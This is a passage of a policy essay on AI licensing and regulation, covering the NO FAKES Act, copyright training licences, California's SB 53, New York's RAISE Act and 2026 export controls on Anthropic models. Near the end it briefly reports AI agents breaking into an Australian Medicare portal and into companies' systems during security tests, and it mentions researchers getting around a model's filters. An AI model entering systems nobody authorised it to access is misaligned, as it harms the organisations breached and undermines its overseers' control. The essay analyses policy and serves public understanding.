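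The right would apply against anyone who made a replica or made it available, including websites. Each copy made, transmitted or displayed would carry a separate $5,000 penalty, so 200 displays of one clip could cost $1 million. A platform that wrongly but reasonably believed the material was lawful would pay at most $1 million. That is a trivial sum for Google, but half the annual revenue of a startup that earns $2 million a year. Websites would have a strong incentive to take down anything that drew a complaint. A user whose lawful video was removed would have 14 days to go to court, which McSherry says big companies can manage but most creators and activists cannot.

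She does credit the bill with some protections for people with little bargaining power. For example, a living performer could not sign away the right entirely, and the bill limited how long anyone could license a child's likeness.

In 2025 the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act introduced a longer version. Trendacosta and McSherry (2025), in *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, say it would require services to keep replicas from reappearing after a complaint, which in practice means installing automatic filters. It would also make people liable for tools that produce unauthorised replicas, if those tools are mainly designed for that purpose or have little other commercial use. This provision probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose language model, but it might cover a voice-cloning startup's product. Trendacosta and McSherry ask who would invest in a tool that an accusation could take offline.

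They argue that this extra infrastructure would make it harder for a new service to challenge Big Tech, and that it is "probably not a coincidence" that some of those companies accept the new version. Rothman (2025) also observed in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* that the bill had grown in an effort to satisfy Google, its subsidiary YouTube and other large technology companies. YouTube already runs a copyright filter, so it would start with much of the equipment and experience that a newcomer would have to acquire. But its support does not prove that it wants to keep rivals out, since a large platform might prefer one federal rule with a clear way to avoid liability.

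Neither version passed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had asked Altman about songwriters in 2023, and other sponsors reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2026. The law firm Manatt wrote in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* that new backers in media and technology might give the bill its best chance so far. The 2026 version adds some remedies for takedown requests made in bad faith, but Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, considers them too weak to deter anyone. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

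McSherry generally prefers laws that target specific harms, so she would fill any gaps with narrow laws. Writing one that EFF supports is difficult. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, covers only intimate or sexual images, but Trendacosta and McSherry call it "deeply flawed" because it pushes platforms to monitor what people post.

### Free training also helps the largest firms

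Authors and publishers can counter the competition argument by saying that if training is free, the biggest AI companies save the most money and the people who wrote the material get nothing. OpenAI itself is arguing for fair use in court. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI's position in a group of lawsuits that includes one by *The New York Times*. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's commentary, mostly approved of the department's position. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reported the department's claim that paid licensing would put US companies at a disadvantage. That claim is about competition between countries, while McSherry and Noble are worried about competition between large and small developers.

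OpenAI's position doesn't refute theirs, because a company may well prefer to pay nothing even if a rule that made everyone pay would protect it from new rivals. But training without licences has not produced many competitors at the top of the market. Developers had mostly trained that way for years before the Carnegie Endowment counted only a few frontier firms, and the price of computing power is a more likely reason for the low number than copyright. Training licences would matter more to smaller developers, who can't compete at that level anyway but may build cheaper or more specialised models.

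Noble answers that stronger antitrust enforcement would deal with dominant firms better than copyright would. It might, but it would not pay any authors, and she doubts that copyright would either. Music labels got large sums from streaming services, including a reported $400 million from Google to a single label, and often failed to share them with artists. The earlier arithmetic partly supports her. A scheme that paid one cent an image would cost the developer $50 million, but a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the training set would get $10. Book authors could get much more, if the Anthropic settlement reflects what their works are worth.

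The cost to small developers depends heavily on how the licence works. Under a collective licence, one organisation represents many owners and a developer makes a single payment, as radio stations do for music. This removes most of the work of finding owners. Under a compulsory licence, the law sets the terms and owners can't refuse. Westlaw could not have refused Ross a licence under a compulsory scheme that covered headnotes. Rights holders have generally preferred voluntary schemes, which let them refuse, and the Copyright Office recommended giving the voluntary market time to develop.

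Under either kind of licence, developers could pay a share of revenue instead of a price per work. At 1 percent, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $200 million and a startup with $2 million would pay $20,000. A volunteer who gave a model away would pay nothing. This would remove most of the disadvantage that McSherry and Noble describe, though companies would argue about which revenue counted, and someone would still have to divide the money. In a 2023 post, McSherry doubted that any licensing regime could keep track of billions of works. That is a serious practical objection, but with a royalty based on revenue, tracking each use would be necessary only to decide which owners to pay, not to set the developer's bill.

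### The Writers Guild's terms

McSherry's own suggestion for protecting creators was collective bargaining. When she wrote, the Writers Guild of America was on strike against the film and television studios. The guild proposed that AI-generated material could not count as source material for a script, and that studios could not credit an author for an AI-generated script. McSherry reasoned that a script without an author would have no copyright, so a studio would have to either pay a writer or release a film whose script anyone could copy. She called this "a major poison pill" for companies that guard their rights closely.

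These terms would not burden AI developers of any size, because they bind studios that want to replace writers. When the strike ended that September, the new contract kept the rule on source material and barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. It did not settle whether companies may train on scripts, and the Guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

Screenwriters were unusually well placed to get such terms because they had a strong union and a few employers who needed them. A freelance illustrator with hundreds of clients has no comparable employer to bargain with, and US antitrust law can treat independent contractors who agree on prices as an illegal cartel.

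## 2025 and 2026: state laws, export controls and informal licensing of AI models

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. EFF replied that the government should not "entrench the biggest companies and gatekeepers with AI licensing schemes". It meant training licences, which it described as a paywall that protects the largest technology and media companies, rather than the developer licences McSherry opposes. It also complained that lawmakers were drafting sweeping rules based on speculation, as it had warned in 2023.

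EFF added one argument, that government agencies were entrenching the largest AI companies by buying unproven systems from them. It wanted agencies to favour tools built on open-source principles and to take public comments before adopting tools that make decisions about people. Such purchasing rules wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

### State laws that spare smaller developers

California and New York passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information rather than get permission. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

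Both laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The first is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The second is $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), creates three groups of developers:

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 | Civil penalty |
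|---|---|---|
| Trains only models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | None |
| Trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup>, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | None |
| Trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup>, with revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report regularly on risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |

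Most small developers are therefore exempt. The middle group would consist mainly of companies that have raised a lot of money but do not yet sell much. Their short report covers details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Nobody has to approve the report, and they can include it in the documentation they publish with the model.

A company that adapts someone else's model might still worry that the law covers it, because the compute count includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the more natural reading, a team that spends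 $600 adapting a model does not have to count the original developer's computation.

New York comes closer to requiring a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement about their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator does not judge whether the model is safe enough, though. An earlier version required yearly independent audits and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed both provisions before the act took effect.

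EFF does not appear to have taken a public position on either law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) does not list it among the bill's supporters or opponents. But EFF had offered to support SB 1047 if legislators rewrote it. In a letter signed by Hayley Tsukayama, EFF (2024) warned that the bill was so unclear that only the richest corporations might be able to operate under it, and objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions turned out to be wrong. It asked legislators to concentrate on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that could give smaller developers an alternative to the big companies' machines.

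SB 53 meets some of these objections. It has no criminal penalties, it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and it includes a plan for CalCompute that depends on funding from the legislature. But it concentrates on catastrophes, a focus that EFF had said distracted lawmakers from present harms.

Anthropic supported SB 53, including its exemptions for smaller companies. Three business groups, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, objected that the bill's requirements depended on the developer's size instead of the model's danger. They cited DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. They have a point on safety grounds, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer. But applying all the duties to every frontier developer would bring back the burden on small firms that McSherry warned about.

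Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the two laws match so closely that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that opponents of state AI laws had predicted. The small-developer exemption may not last. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds every year.

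### From a voluntary framework to an export ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models as the FDA approves medicines. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the technology industry and other White House officials objected.

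On 2 June, Trump signed a milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, this part could not be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement by executive order without authority from Congress.

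A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

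The department's action was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that it was probably relying on export regulations that let officials impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. These regulations can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein found this legal basis plausible but doubted that it covered ordinary use of a model over the internet, since customers never receive the weights.

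The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's filters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the researchers had made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had found only minor flaws, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

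Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable became available again the next day. The government had required a licence for two named models from one company for 18 days.

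### A licence without a licensing law

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the government had asked it to. It got approval for a broad release in July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials now set the standards for the most powerful models, helped to choose who got them early and decided when the public could have them. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

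OpenAI was answering a request, and nobody has shown that the government would have punished it for refusing. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so "voluntary" overstates how free it was to refuse. The arrangement also lacks some protections that a licensing law could provide. Altman's proposed agency might have given applicants a published test and the right to appeal to a court, whereas a startup cannot read this framework to find out whether it applies.

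Conner thought the government should keep the power to act. He wanted Congress to consider letting presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, also called for legislation. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026), he complained that within a few weeks the administration had gone from opposing any AI regulation to shutting down the most advanced models.

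### Noble and McSherry on the Anthropic controls

On 18 June, while the controls were still in force, McSherry and Tori Noble published *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), which connected the controls to an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it until a court temporarily blocked the sanctions. EFF filed a brief in that case arguing that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public stance.

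The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on a single company by private letter, ten days after the executive order of 2 June. Noble and McSherry mistakenly say the administration imposed them in "a recent executive order", but the 2 June order contains no export controls. The mistake understates their case, because an executive order would at least have been public.

They argue that AI rules should respond to real risks and be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public". They say the controls did not meet this standard because other models had similar hacking abilities and faced only the voluntary framework. Anthropic's later tests support that comparison for Fable. It is harder to defend for Mythos, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. A special rule for Mythos might have been reasonable, but the government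 applied the same rule to both models.

In the article, Noble and McSherry mainly worry that officials will use their power arbitrarily and that the public will lose access to tools for expression. McSherry had raised both problems in 2023, when she compared AI to the printing press, but they were secondary to her argument about market entry. The article has little to do with that argument, since they do not discuss compliance costs or startups and they defend one of the leading companies. They also concede that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided the rules are rational and evenhanded. That leaves room for a narrow rule on dangerous models, perhaps even some kind of licence, though they don't say so.

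### "Code is speech"

Noble and McSherry base their free-speech argument on the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, and the next year a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had too little protection from delay and too little recourse to the courts.

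*Bernstein* has limited value as a precedent because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could rule again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third appeals court ruled against EFF's side and upheld an order stopping a magazine from publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even when the code is also speech.

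The June letter has some of the faults that the *Bernstein* panel criticised. It took effect at once, and Anthropic says it gave no details of the security concern. The comparison is less convincing for the models themselves, because Bernstein had written source code that other programmers could read and learn from, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training. Anthropic also wasn't trying to publish the weights. It kept them on servers and sold access, so its customers' freedom to use the models is more relevant than its own freedom to publish.

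A developer releasing an open-weight model would be in a position closer to Bernstein's, because it could not check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the file. The only safe way to obey a letter like the one Anthropic received would be not to publish the model.

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls for much of the 1990s, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict US controls on encryption and other technologies encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. He also thinks uncontrolled access to AI would be dangerous, and admits that he sees no clearly better choice.

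### Who bore the cost of the controls

McSherry predicted in 2023 that licensing would protect dominant firms. In 2026 the government's restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, so any immediate benefit went to their competitors, including those abroad. Kerry reported that the ban on foreign users had strengthened other countries' interest in building their own AI.

Those competitors were not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. An 18-day ban uses up roughly a fifth of that lead. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, which was what worried the government.

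A three-month gap suggests that the leading firms' technical advantage is fragile, but it does not show that small companies can compete. Kimi's developer has raised a lot of money, and the best American open-weight model, about six months behind, came from Amazon.

The dispute's outcome fits McSherry's prediction better. Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with several parts of the government on the approach behind the June order. Afterwards it promised to assign teams to joint research with officials and to provide computing power for government tests. A company with ten employees could not offer that. If approval depends on good relations with several agencies, the fixed cost could be higher than under a published licensing rule.

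Anthropic also began drafting a scale, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for rating how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. It hopes the scale will become the basis of industry-wide rules. Letting incumbents write the standards for their own regulation is a well-known route to regulatory capture. But a public scale could also protect newcomers from arbitrary decisions. This one would give a low score on one of its four measures to a technique that gets no more from a model than existing tools provide, which Anthropic says was true of the technique Amazon discovered.

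### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a law before the letter arrived. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, he argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed legislation for frontier labs would include:

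- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the labs
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks, who had defended the June controls, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Anthropic already works with outside testers, so mandatory testing would burden it less than a new rival, and the power to block training could be used to stop a challenger before it had a product. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to the companies with the strongest models, and 90 days is about their entire lead over the best open-weight model. Chinese developers would not have to wait under a US law. The effect on smaller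 US firms depends on how Congress defines a frontier lab. A threshold like California's would exempt most of them, but without one the plan would raise the same problem as the 2023 licensing proposals.

### Documented harms in 2026

McSherry had advised lawmakers to deal with documented harms before speculative ones. By late 2026, some risks that were largely hypothetical when she wrote had led to real incidents. In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real companies or organisations during security tests. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks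 by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

EFF's emphasis had not changed much. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026), published on 18 September, four of McSherry's colleagues wrote that the most immediate concerns were harms such as biased employment decisions, not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence". Biased decisions remain a serious problem, and none of the incidents involved superintelligence. But models were already breaking into computers that nobody had meant them to attack, so lawmakers' worries about this are no longer speculative.

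McSherry's approach fits the attacks carried out by people fairly well. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and Trump's June order directed prosecutors to prioritise cases involving AI. The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Some attackers used cheap open models, which would still have been available to them if the leading US labs had needed a licence.

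Existing law fits the break-ins by the companies' own models less well. US computer-crime law mostly covers people who break in on purpose, and here nobody did. SB 53 would not require companies to report most such incidents either, because its definition generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September. A law requiring developers to tell victims promptly when a model breaks into their systems would address a documented harm without requiring anyone to get permission to release a model.
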